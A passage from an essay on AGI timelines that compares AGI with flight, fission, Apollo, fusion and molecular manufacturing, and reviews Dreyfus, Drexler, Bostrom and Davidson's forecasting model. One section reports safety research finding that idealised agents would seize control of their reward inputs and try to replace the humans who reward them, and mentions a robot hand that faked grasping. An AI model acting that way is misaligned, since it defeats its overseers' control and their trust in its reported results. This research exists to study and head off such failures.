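| Money | Under $1,000 for the Wrights | About $2 billion | About $25 billion | Tens of billions over decades |
| Time taken | 104 years from Cayley's design | 9 years from Szilard's idea | 8 years from Kennedy's speech | Over 70 years, unfinished |

In these four cases, having an existence proof did not correlate with success. The two fastest projects, fission and the Moon landing, had none, while fusion power, which has not yet succeeded, has had two for over seventy years, the Sun and the hydrogen bomb. An existence proof is most useful to people who can't calculate whether something will work. Apollo's engineers could calculate this, so they had less need of one.

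All four technologies had a fairly exact goal and a way to measure partial progress, so neither feature can explain why fusion is late. The usual measure for fusion combines the fuel's density and temperature with how long it keeps its heat. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) charts decades of experiments against this measure. People can therefore measure their progress for decades without reaching the goal. Spending does not explain the difference either, since the Wrights succeeded after spending less than many people spent on a house.

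A good theory seems to matter more. Fission and the Moon landing went quickly once physicists could calculate most of what they needed. The Wrights lacked a full theory of lift, but they could test a wing cheaply and try another the same day. Fusion researchers had neither advantage, because they could not predict how plasma would behave and each new machine took years to build.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from looking at four cases and then choosing the features that fit. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether each technology had each of six features. The chance that at least one feature would be present in all three successes and absent from fusion is

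$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^6 \approx 0.32.$$

So chance alone would produce a perfect "explanation" about a third of the time.

The times in the last row also depend on which event they are counted from. Flight took 104 years from Cayley's design but four from the Wrights' first serious work in 1899. Fission took nine years from Szilard's idea but four from the discovery in Berlin. For AI, the count could start in 1950 with Turing, or in 2012, when neural networks began to do well at recognising photographs. Average waiting times across many technologies are a better guide than any of these figures.

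Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Newcomb and Rutherford because events proved them wrong so soon. Newcomb himself described sceptics who were right. When Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives, enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the plan absurd. People rarely compare AGI with rainmaking or with molecular manufacturing, which still does not exist although its supporters calculated decades ago that it was possible. Although Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, he was right to warn against reasoning that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible."

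### How AGI differs

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but the Sun shows the same for fusion, and no commercial fusion plant exists yet. Possibility alone is therefore weak evidence that AGI will be built. The bigger difference from fission and the Moon landing is that AGI engineers have no theory of intelligence to work from. They train language models rather than design each ability, and can't predict which abilities will result.

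AI engineers do have rules of thumb based on measurement. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a language model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as engineers add data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In their formula, ten times as many parameters cut one part of the error by a little more than half. The formula is closer to Lilienthal's tables than to the rocket equation. Engineers can use it to plan the next model, but not to work out how low the error must be before a model can do a scientist's job.

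The Wrights built a working aeroplane with good measurements and an incomplete theory of flight, so the lack of a theory of intelligence is not a strong reason to think that AGI will never arrive. But without such a theory nobody can calculate how much work remains, which is a strong reason to distrust precise dates.

People also don't agree on what would count as AGI. In 1941 Fermi knew that his neutron multiplication factor was 0.13 short of the value needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. When Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, supporters and critics of the programme could agree that he had reached it. People who disagree about whether AGI has already arrived can hardly agree on how far away it is. This makes all four histories poorer guides to AGI, for optimists and sceptics alike.

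Other differences make AGI more likely to be built. The most important may be that unfinished versions can be sold. Plenty of people will pay for a program that does 90% of a task, whereas a fusion reactor that returns 90% of the energy it uses has no customers. The Moon landings earned nothing, and the United States stopped paying for them after 1972. AI companies can spend their income on the next model, which makes a serious attempt more likely to last as long as it needs to. But they may find specialised tools more profitable than general ones.

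Software is also easy to change. As Shulman notes, people can copy it, edit it and run it faster on faster hardware. Once a program can do a job, people can make thousands of copies within days, while every new reactor has to be built separately. Failed experiments are usually easier to recover from too. A programmer can often undo a bad change in minutes, whereas Lawrence Livermore had to lower its laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while workers refurbished 192 modules weighing a ton each.

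This advantage is smaller for the largest models, which take months and a great deal of money to train. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first, as the Wrights did with small wings. The Wrights' results carried over to full size, but Nuckolls's calculation for laser fusion was wrong by a factor of about 2,000. Some findings from small models will not carry over to large ones, and researchers may have to pay to train a large model to find out which.

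Finally, AI can speed up its own development, as METR found at Anthropic, whereas aeroplanes did not help to design better aeroplanes. AI also helps other fields. Livermore's staff recently gave a hand-drawn diagram of a fuel capsule to a system based on a language model, which set up and ran thousands of simulations to produce a new design. But a better fuel capsule does not help to design the next one in the way that better AI can help to make still better AI. How much this shortens the wait for AGI depends on whether the remaining problems get harder faster than AI's help improves.

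### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Partial progress is good evidence only if it leads towards the goal. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the Moon. Every branch brings him closer, but he will never get there that way.

Dreyfus thought that AI research kept running into unexpected difficulty after early success. Machine translation was his clearest example. By 1954 researchers had a working mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time, and many thought good translation was close. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on it, concluded that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's term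 "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating early success as a sign that the goal is close.

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw.

The older technologies include similar false starts. In 1783 two Frenchmen rose over Paris in a hot-air balloon, but better balloons did not lead to the aeroplane. The National Ignition Facility's fusion records may be a present-day example. The facility's main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons, and its energy gain could keep rising without its laser becoming efficient enough for a power station.

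A man climbing a tree to reach the Moon would climb the first twenty branches just as quickly whether or not the tree reached that far, so his progress should not change his estimate of how likely he is to get there.

Dreyfus also predicted where computers would fail. He expected them to do well at simple formal tasks, such as draughts and elementary logic, and at rote association. He thought they would have little success in chess and Go without human help. He thought digital computers could not handle everyday activities that depend on context, such as using natural language or recognising distorted patterns. He argued that people tolerate ambiguity and notice what matters without listing every possibility, which a machine that works through discrete steps can't do.

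In a scathing reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to think that none would. By then an MIT chess program had beaten Dreyfus. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Language models, which run on digital computers, now translate, explain jokes and answer vague questions.

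Hubert Dreyfus was therefore wrong about what digital computers could do, but he was largely right about the methods of his time. Programmers never achieved good translation with hand-written rules, and a rival approach succeeded instead. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics and simplified models of the brain. Today's systems descend mainly from the second. In 1965 Dreyfus had quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that tasks like translation might need a computer whose individual parts do not carry out "simple, easily described functions". Neural networks fit that description fairly well, although engineers run them as programs on ordinary computers.

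Dreyfus's objection could also apply to language models, whose progress might stop short of general intelligence. But their success is better evidence than the successes of 1965, because it is much broader. Each early program did one thing, so a program that proved geometry theorems could not play chess. A single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, and it succeeds in areas where Dreyfus expected failure. If the method were near its limit, the limit would probably show most clearly in work that needs judgement. The models are weaker at such work but improving, so the evidence does not settle whether the method is near its limit.

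Even if today's methods fall short, researchers can change methods, as they have before. Dreyfus noted that people did eventually turn lead into gold, after they gave up alchemy and learned to alter the atomic nucleus. In AI, the change from hand-written rules to trained networks came about half a century after Simon's prediction. If another change took that long, most current forecasts of when AGI will arrive would be wrong, but the forecast that it will arrive eventually would be much less affected.

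## Can calculations from physical law tell us what will be built?

Apollo's engineers had no example of a trip to the Moon to copy, but they could calculate what one would require. The American engineer Eric Drexler uses the term *exploratory engineering* for using known physics to calculate the capabilities of machines that no one can build yet. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) contrasts this with conventional engineering, which aims to build something specific fairly soon.

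In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if the print were 25,000 times smaller in each direction. The smallest printed dots would still be about 32 atoms across, which is enough atoms to form them. He could calculate this without knowing how anyone would write so small. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) reports that in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

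Calculations about unbuilt machines can easily go wrong, so Drexler set himself strict rules in an appendix to his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Phoenix quotes some of them in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than any that accepted physics describes. He also leaves wide safety margins and aims only for "lower bounds" on performance, showing that some machine could do at least that well without saying how to make it.

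### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Drexler takes as his model Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who published the rocket equation in 1903. Tsiolkovsky proposed a rocket that would burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and argued that it could reach orbit.

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 4.2 kilometres a second, which hydrogen can provide, the rocket equation requires a rocket about 9 times as heavy full as empty. If the exhaust speed were only 3 kilometres a second, the ratio would rise to 23, leaving very little weight for anything but fuel. But if two stages each provided half the speed, each would have to burn only enough fuel to reduce the rocket's weight by a factor of 4.8. So a rocket could reach orbit even if its engines were much worse than expected.

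Drexler explains, in a passage that appears in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), that early in the twentieth century people understood the physics of rockets but lacked the skills to build large ones. They could still estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and it rose about 12 metres. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper. By then governments were paying for large rockets, mainly because they wanted missiles. Nobody could have worked out from the rocket equation that reaching orbit would take 54 years rather than 20 or 200.

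### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's main subject is *molecular manufacturing*, in which machines would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at precisely chosen places. He described it for the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which became the basis of *Nanosystems*. *Nanosystems* begins with the forces between atoms and the effects of heat, friction and radiation. It then covers bearings, gears, motors and a computer made of sliding rods, followed by a complete factory. Drexler finishes by working backwards from the factory, through simpler machines that could build it, to molecules that chemists might make with existing methods.

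Smaller machines can work faster. A part that moves a distance $L$ at speed $v$ can repeat the movement about $v/L$ times a second, so a part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, can repeat it a million times as often. Drexler calculated that suitable machines could carry out about a million chemical steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. He summarised these results in a public exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

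Even at a million atoms a second, one arm would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. With 10^16 arms, the job would take less than an hour and a half. Nobody could build that many arms one by one, which is why Drexler wanted factories that could make more factories. Starting from one arm, it would take about 53 doublings to reach 10^16.

Safety margins are especially useful for dealing with heat, which makes every small part vibrate. If an arm behaves like a spring with stiffness $k_s$, its tip typically strays from its resting position by

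$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose that it fails whenever it misses by more than 0.077 nanometres, which is half the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. It will fail about once in 6,500 attempts. Making it four times as stiff halves the typical error, and failures drop to about one in 25 trillion. A designer who is unsure of the exact stiffness can therefore add a generous margin and still trust the result.

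This covers only errors of position. When two molecules meet in the right place, they may still react in the wrong way.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Living cells are good evidence that molecular machines can exist, but much weaker evidence that the kind Drexler proposed for molecular manufacturing would work. A ribosome, a molecular machine found in every cell, builds proteins one amino acid at a time from genetic instructions. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones described examples like this as Drexler's most compelling argument. But cells are soft and wet, and they use the constant jostling of molecules, while Drexler proposed stiff, dry machines that resist it.

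Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were physically impossible. He thought a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms in place. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he wrote that they need water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and arms, not enzymes, to bring the molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with.

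In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will usually produce the wrong reaction. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right about the fingers, since he had never proposed them. Smalley's question about the list was much better, because the factory needs many reliable reactions and the general laws of physics don't specify them. But Smalley was wrong to conclude from Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy that the idea could not work. The lack of large rockets in 1903 didn't show that nobody could reach orbit, either.

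### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Two days after the letters appeared, in December 2003, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring a study of the related question of whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure without anything placing them, as water molecules do when water freezes. The resulting National Research Council report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found that manufacturers were already using self-assembly to make materials and simple devices.

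Complicated products are harder because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each of $N$ parts has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, the chance that every part is right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

With an error rate of one in a million, a product with a million parts is perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts is perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells deal with this by sorting parts and correcting errors.

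The committee also chose to consider Drexler's broader proposals. It accepted that his arguments used established science and that people could calculate how such systems might perform. But experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas, so the committee concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that engineers would eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also concluded that nobody could reliably predict the best path for research. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable, but it "does not tell one how to build it". The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

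The committee compared Drexler's work with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper and with studies of space elevators, which would carry cargo into space along a carbon nanotube cable. Engineers have since launched thousands of satellites on rockets, but nobody has built a space elevator. The rocket and space elevator proposals used a similar method, so we can't tell from the method alone whether Drexler's factories will be built.

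The committee also estimated roughly when a different technology, chip manufacturing, would reach the scale of atoms. This would take about 40 years if the smallest features on mass-produced chips continued to halve in size about every five years, because eight halvings would reduce the 90 nanometres of the time to about 0.35. The estimate came from an industry trend, not from physical law, and the committee warned that the trend depended on many things that nobody could predict.

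### From calculation to laboratory

Jones wrote in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a mid-2000s post on his blog Soft Machines, that *Nanosystems* was a careful book with no obvious errors and that its proposals did not obviously break any physical law. However, many vital components were still "black boxes", meaning that Drexler had specified what they should do but not how. Jones also expected surface forces, which are very strong at this scale, to make moving parts stick together. Supporters also disagreed about the route. Drexler preferred to start with soft molecules such as proteins, while Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build with diamond from the start.

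The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which supported Drexler's ideas, had called it plausible that a working fabricator would be built "within a decade". Jones thought this highly implausible, and about two decades later nobody has built one. In a comment under Jones's post, the physicist Philip Moriarty wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated even one of the chemical steps in *Nanosystems*.

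Experimenters have begun to do chemistry of this kind. In 2026 researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to transfer pairs of carbon atoms from molecules to chosen sites on a silicon surface. They placed pairs at several sites in a pattern and also joined successive pairs into chains. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter on cryonics, relates the result to the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. The result is good evidence that controlled chemistry on a dry surface can work. But it adds only a little to Smalley's short list, and a factory would have to place about 10^25 atoms to make a kilogram of material.

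Even enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing have modest near-term plans. Somewhereville's *Between The Protein And The Flywheel*, by a researcher in the field, considers only early designs with "no moving parts", which excludes the gears and bearings that fill *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, finds that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments. Molecular manufacturing, like fusion power, is still unfinished decades after physicists saw no physical law that ruled it out.

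### Distance and speed

The economist Robin Hanson admires Drexler's *Nanosystems* and thinks Drexler is "absolutely right" that physical law allows molecular manufacturing. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he objects that we can infer little from this about how soon people will achieve it, and warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". Drexler's calculations are consistent with steady progress over a few centuries, and also with progress slowing tenfold and taking millennia.

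Hanson guessed in 2013 that people had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, which suggested to him that one to three centuries remained. If people have covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in 27 years and continue at the same pace, the time left is

$$27 \times \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

This gives 243 years for 10% and 63 years for 30%, so his range is slightly high. The range is also only a guess, since nobody has a good way to measure the fraction.

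His main point is stronger than his estimate. Drexler himself describes exploratory engineering as a study of the "timeless implications of known physical law". Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* (1991), which he wrote with two co-authors, adds that people could have analysed molecular nanotechnology forty years earlier, though not built it. An analysis that could have reached the same answer in 1951 as in 1991 can't tell us when the technology will be built. Nor can Edge's *Drexler's Law*, which holds that technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law", a claim similar to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture.

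Drexler replied, in a letter that Hanson published on Overcoming Bias, that he wrote about potential and did not predict dates. He also rejected Hanson's measure of progress. He said most of the money for "nanotechnology" had gone into materials science, so using that field's progress to forecast molecular manufacturing was like forecasting airliners from progress in catapults. He added that molecular scientists had meanwhile gone from building precise structures of hundreds of atoms to building structures of many millions. This is a fair objection to the 10% to 30% figure, but it also supports Hanson's view that the speed of progress depends on what people choose to fund, which nobody can calculate from physics.

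One of Hanson's readers accepted a delay of a century or two if human minds did the work, but expected advanced AI to shorten it. If AI made every part of the research ten times as fast, Hanson's one to three centuries would shrink to 10 to 30 years. But laboratory experiments that AI can't speed up would limit the gain, just as work other than coding limits how much AI speeds up software releases. AI research has less of this problem because most of its experiments run on computers.

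### When "if" becomes "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that writers on future technology often start with a possibility and end up treating it as a fact. One of his examples in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. The claim starts with an "if", but its second half is a call to act now, as though the only question were when the technology would arrive.

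Suppose there is a 90% chance that molecular manufacturing would transform the economy if it arrived by 2050, but only a 5% chance that it will arrive by then. The chance of such a transformation by 2050 is then 4.5%, but someone who forgets the "if" will act as though it were 90%.

Nordmann blames part of the problem on a failure to distinguish what the laws of nature allow from what people can build. He has also called for scientists to explain the difference in public, as Jones reports in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*. Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures when present technologies need attention.

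Nordmann applied the same criticism to AI. In 2006 Bostrom had written that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as though it made both outcomes equally likely. This seems unfair, because a possibility can deserve consideration without having a 50% chance, and Bostrom's advice looks sensible twenty years later. Still, Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out doesn't tell us how probable it is.

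The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, not on what is most likely. If an outcome is bad enough, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for it even when it is very improbable. For example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 10 lives, while a 50% chance of losing 10 lives is an expected loss of 5. Her reply is a convincing defence of thinking about unlikely technologies, but it gives no reason to think anyone is more likely to build them, so someone can accept both her argument and Nordmann's warning about the missing "if".

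### Exploratory engineering for AI

Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed using the method to study the safety of future AI. Instead of materials and forces, they start from mathematical descriptions of agents. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment $\mu$ it might be in, and gives more weight to simple ones, as his and Legg's measure of intelligence does. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the weight of each environment is proportional to

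$$2^{-K(\mu)} \times \mu(h),$$

where $K(\mu)$ is again the length of the environment's shortest description and $\mu(h)$ is the probability of those observations in it, given the actions. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13. AIXI starts out favouring the simpler one by 8 to 1. If its observations are then 16 times as likely in the other, it favours that one by 2 to 1. It always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

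No computer can run AIXI, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude its original form from exploratory engineering and rely on versions that need only finite computation. Researchers can prove things about such agents without knowing how to build a practical one. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would seize control of their own inputs to maximize their reward. Rats did much the same in 1950s experiments when they could press a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuits, and some stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

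Researchers have also used the method to look for remedies. Hibbard found that an agent can avoid the first problem if it knows something about its environment in advance and judges outcomes by its own model of the world rather than by a reward signal. Dewey proposed agents that would use evidence about people's preferences to learn what they value.

These results apply to any agent with the right mathematical form, whatever it is made of, so they don't require a full theory of intelligence. Real systems may not have that form, and it isn't clear that language models do. But the robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping an object made a similar mistake, so studying idealised agents can help us anticipate problems in real ones.

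Calculation can't yet do for AGI what it did for spaceflight. Tsiolkovsky could calculate how much fuel a rocket needed, and engineers could judge whether that amount was reasonable. A computable version of AIXI that tried every description up to 1,000 bits long would have to consider more than 10^301 of them, which no computer could ever do. This supports the claim that general intelligence is computable, but not that it is feasible. To show feasibility, engineers would have to calculate how much computing power and data a much more efficient design needs, and they still lack the theory of intelligence to do so.

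## Do possible and wanted technologies always arrive, and how soon?

People sometimes reach a goal that nobody could plan a route to, because many of them kept looking for long enough. Nick Bostrom generalized this idea into a hypothesis, the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain all "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009).

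By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. If AGI is possible in this sense, the conjecture implies that somebody will build it unless research stops first. This would supply the everyday argument's missing step from "possible" to "achieved", but not a date.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. Airships almost disappeared after the 1930s, but people can still cross oceans by air. People may also obtain a capability and never use it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version, in which people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow. This version omits the words "important" and "basic", which makes it much harder to believe, because physics allows endless capabilities that nobody would want.

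Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour decides which corners fill first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Similarly, a neglected technology can become easy because instruments and knowledge have improved elsewhere. Neural networks, for example, did much better once researchers could train them on chips designed for video games. But sand rolls into corners by itself, whereas some technologies may need one concentrated effort on the scale of the Apollo program, and many small efforts might never add up to it.

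Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach, however long people tried, which is roughly what Landgrebe and Smith believe about AGI. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued.

### If research stops

The condition that research continues might not be met, because a catastrophe could end or cripple humanity. In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom cites several estimates of this risk. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of surviving this century were no better than even. Bostrom himself had argued in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster this century below 25%, counting any disaster that would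 cause extinction or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. He adds that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it, so published estimates may be too high.

Suppose that every year there is a chance $p$ that people achieve some technology and a chance $r$ that research stops for good. The chance that they ever achieve it is then roughly

$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

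A difficult technology might have a 1 in 300 chance of being achieved each year ($p$). If research has a 25% chance of ending in every century, its yearly chance of ending ($r$) is about 0.29%, and the chance of ever succeeding is about 54%. If research has only a 1% chance of ending per century, the chance of success is 97%. So someone can fully accept the conjecture and still be very unsure that AGI will ever arrive.

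### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts has looked for cases where people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but didn't. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* focuses on cases where somebody gave up a large benefit because pursuing it would have harmed others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated. The values are rough orders of magnitude.

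| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
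| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards slow the research |

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show much faster whether the vaccine works. AI Impacts attributes the delay to "asymmetric justice". An ethics board can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but not if thousands of strangers die waiting for a vaccine.

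These cases are good evidence against the idea that people always pursue whatever would be profitable, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's conjecture. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, but other countries still run theirs, so people have the capability. Researchers also know how to conduct a challenge trial. Large-scale geoengineering is the only one of the three that nobody has done, and it could still happen.

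Cost has also held technologies back. The end of the Moon landings is an example, but it doesn't contradict the conjecture either, because the conjecture implies only that people will obtain a capability, not that they will keep it. AI Impacts also lists two cases it has not investigated, the slow start of nuclear weapons research in the Second World War and the "AI winters", when funding for AI collapsed after disappointing results. People later resumed the work in both cases.

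A technology never arrives only if everyone who could build it holds back. Suppose ten countries could build something, and each has a 90% chance of abstaining for a century. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain is 0.9^10, or about 35%. One exception is enough, as happened with human genetic engineering, another case on AI Impacts' list. Most scientists opposed editing the genes of embryos that would become children, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the gene-edited twins had already been born.

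Countries sometimes decide together, however. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and the agreement has largely held. A similar agreement on AGI would be harder to keep, because AGI has no cheap substitute, unlike those gases, and because its developers expect to profit from it. But a dangerous AGI could also harm the people who built it, which gives them a reason for restraint that a drug company deciding about a challenge trial doesn't have.

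AI Impacts searched specifically for cases of restraint, so we can't use its list to estimate how common restraint is. To do that, someone would have to list every technology that people had a strong incentive to build and count how many they chose not to build.

### Can "eventually" be wrong?

The conjecture sets no deadline, so nobody will be able to show that it has failed by a given date. If a technology doesn't exist in 2100, a believer can say that people will build it later, and can say the same in 2200. Herbert Simon's prediction about the "visible future" has the same weakness. A halt in research wouldn't refute the conjecture either, because it applies only if research continues. And because the conjecture covers only "important" and "basic" technologies, a believer can say that anything people never build wasn't important.

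Evidence can still make the conjecture more or less plausible, especially if someone adds a deadline. One could claim that people achieve at least half of all ambitious technologies within a century of starting serious work. Historians could test this by starting from lists of past goals, so that failures were included. Tom Davidson, whose model is the best-known attempt to forecast from history when AGI will arrive, suggests testing his method in a similar way, by checking how well it would have predicted the developments that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century.

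In his shorter essay, Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical technologies will arrive whether they think the technologies are infeasible or only that they will take a long time. Will people still lack them in fifty years, in two hundred, in ten thousand? The question is useful to sceptics, many of whom would probably concede the longest period, and to enthusiasts, who may be confident about the next ten thousand years without having any reason to be confident about the next ten.

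### Davidson's model

Davidson set out his model in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Once a year this person hears how many people have worked on AI, how much computing power they have used, and whether anybody has built AGI, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson asks what this person should have expected in 2021.

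One way to estimate the chance of AGI is a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. If each trial were a month long, the chance for the first ten years would rise to 99%.

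Davidson keeps the method but replaces Laplace's 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If this probability is $1/N$, the simplest version is like having already seen $N$ imaginary years, with a success in one of them (a "virtual success"). Each real year of failure adds one to the total number of years, so after $n$ failures the chance of success in the next year is $1/(N+n)$.

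The chance of failing in the first year is $(N-1)/N$, in the second $N/(N+1)$, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of no success in $n$ years is

$$\frac{N-1}{N} \times \frac{N}{N+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{N+n-2}{N+n-1} = \frac{N-1}{N+n-1}.$$

Davidson's central value for $N$ is 300. The chance of no AGI in the first hundred years is then 299/399, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so $N$ had in effect become 364. The chance of AGI in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 was

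$$1 - \frac{363}{379} \approx 4.2\%.$$

If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, the effective $N$ will be 370, and the chance for the ten years from 2027 to 2036 will be 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. This is lower mainly because fewer years are left, since the chance for a single year will have fallen only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

Long failure is also surprisingly weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Imagine someone who gave impossibility a 10% chance in 1956. If AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure were certain. If it is possible and $N$ is 300, they had a chance of 299/363, or about 82%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that AGI is impossible becomes

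$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.82} \approx 12\%.$$

The failure to build AGI so far should worry optimists much more than people who expected slow progress. Davidson calculates that someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and a 1 in 10 chance of building it in the first year if it was possible, should have been 67% sure by 2020 that it was impossible. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the 20% would have risen only to 23%.

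Davidson also counted trials in two ways that didn't rely on calendar years. One counted a trial for every 1% increase in the total work that researchers had done, and the other for every 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would take place before 2036. The central estimates for AGI by that year were 8% and 15%. He combined these two methods with the calendar-year one, with some allowance for a later starting date and an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100.

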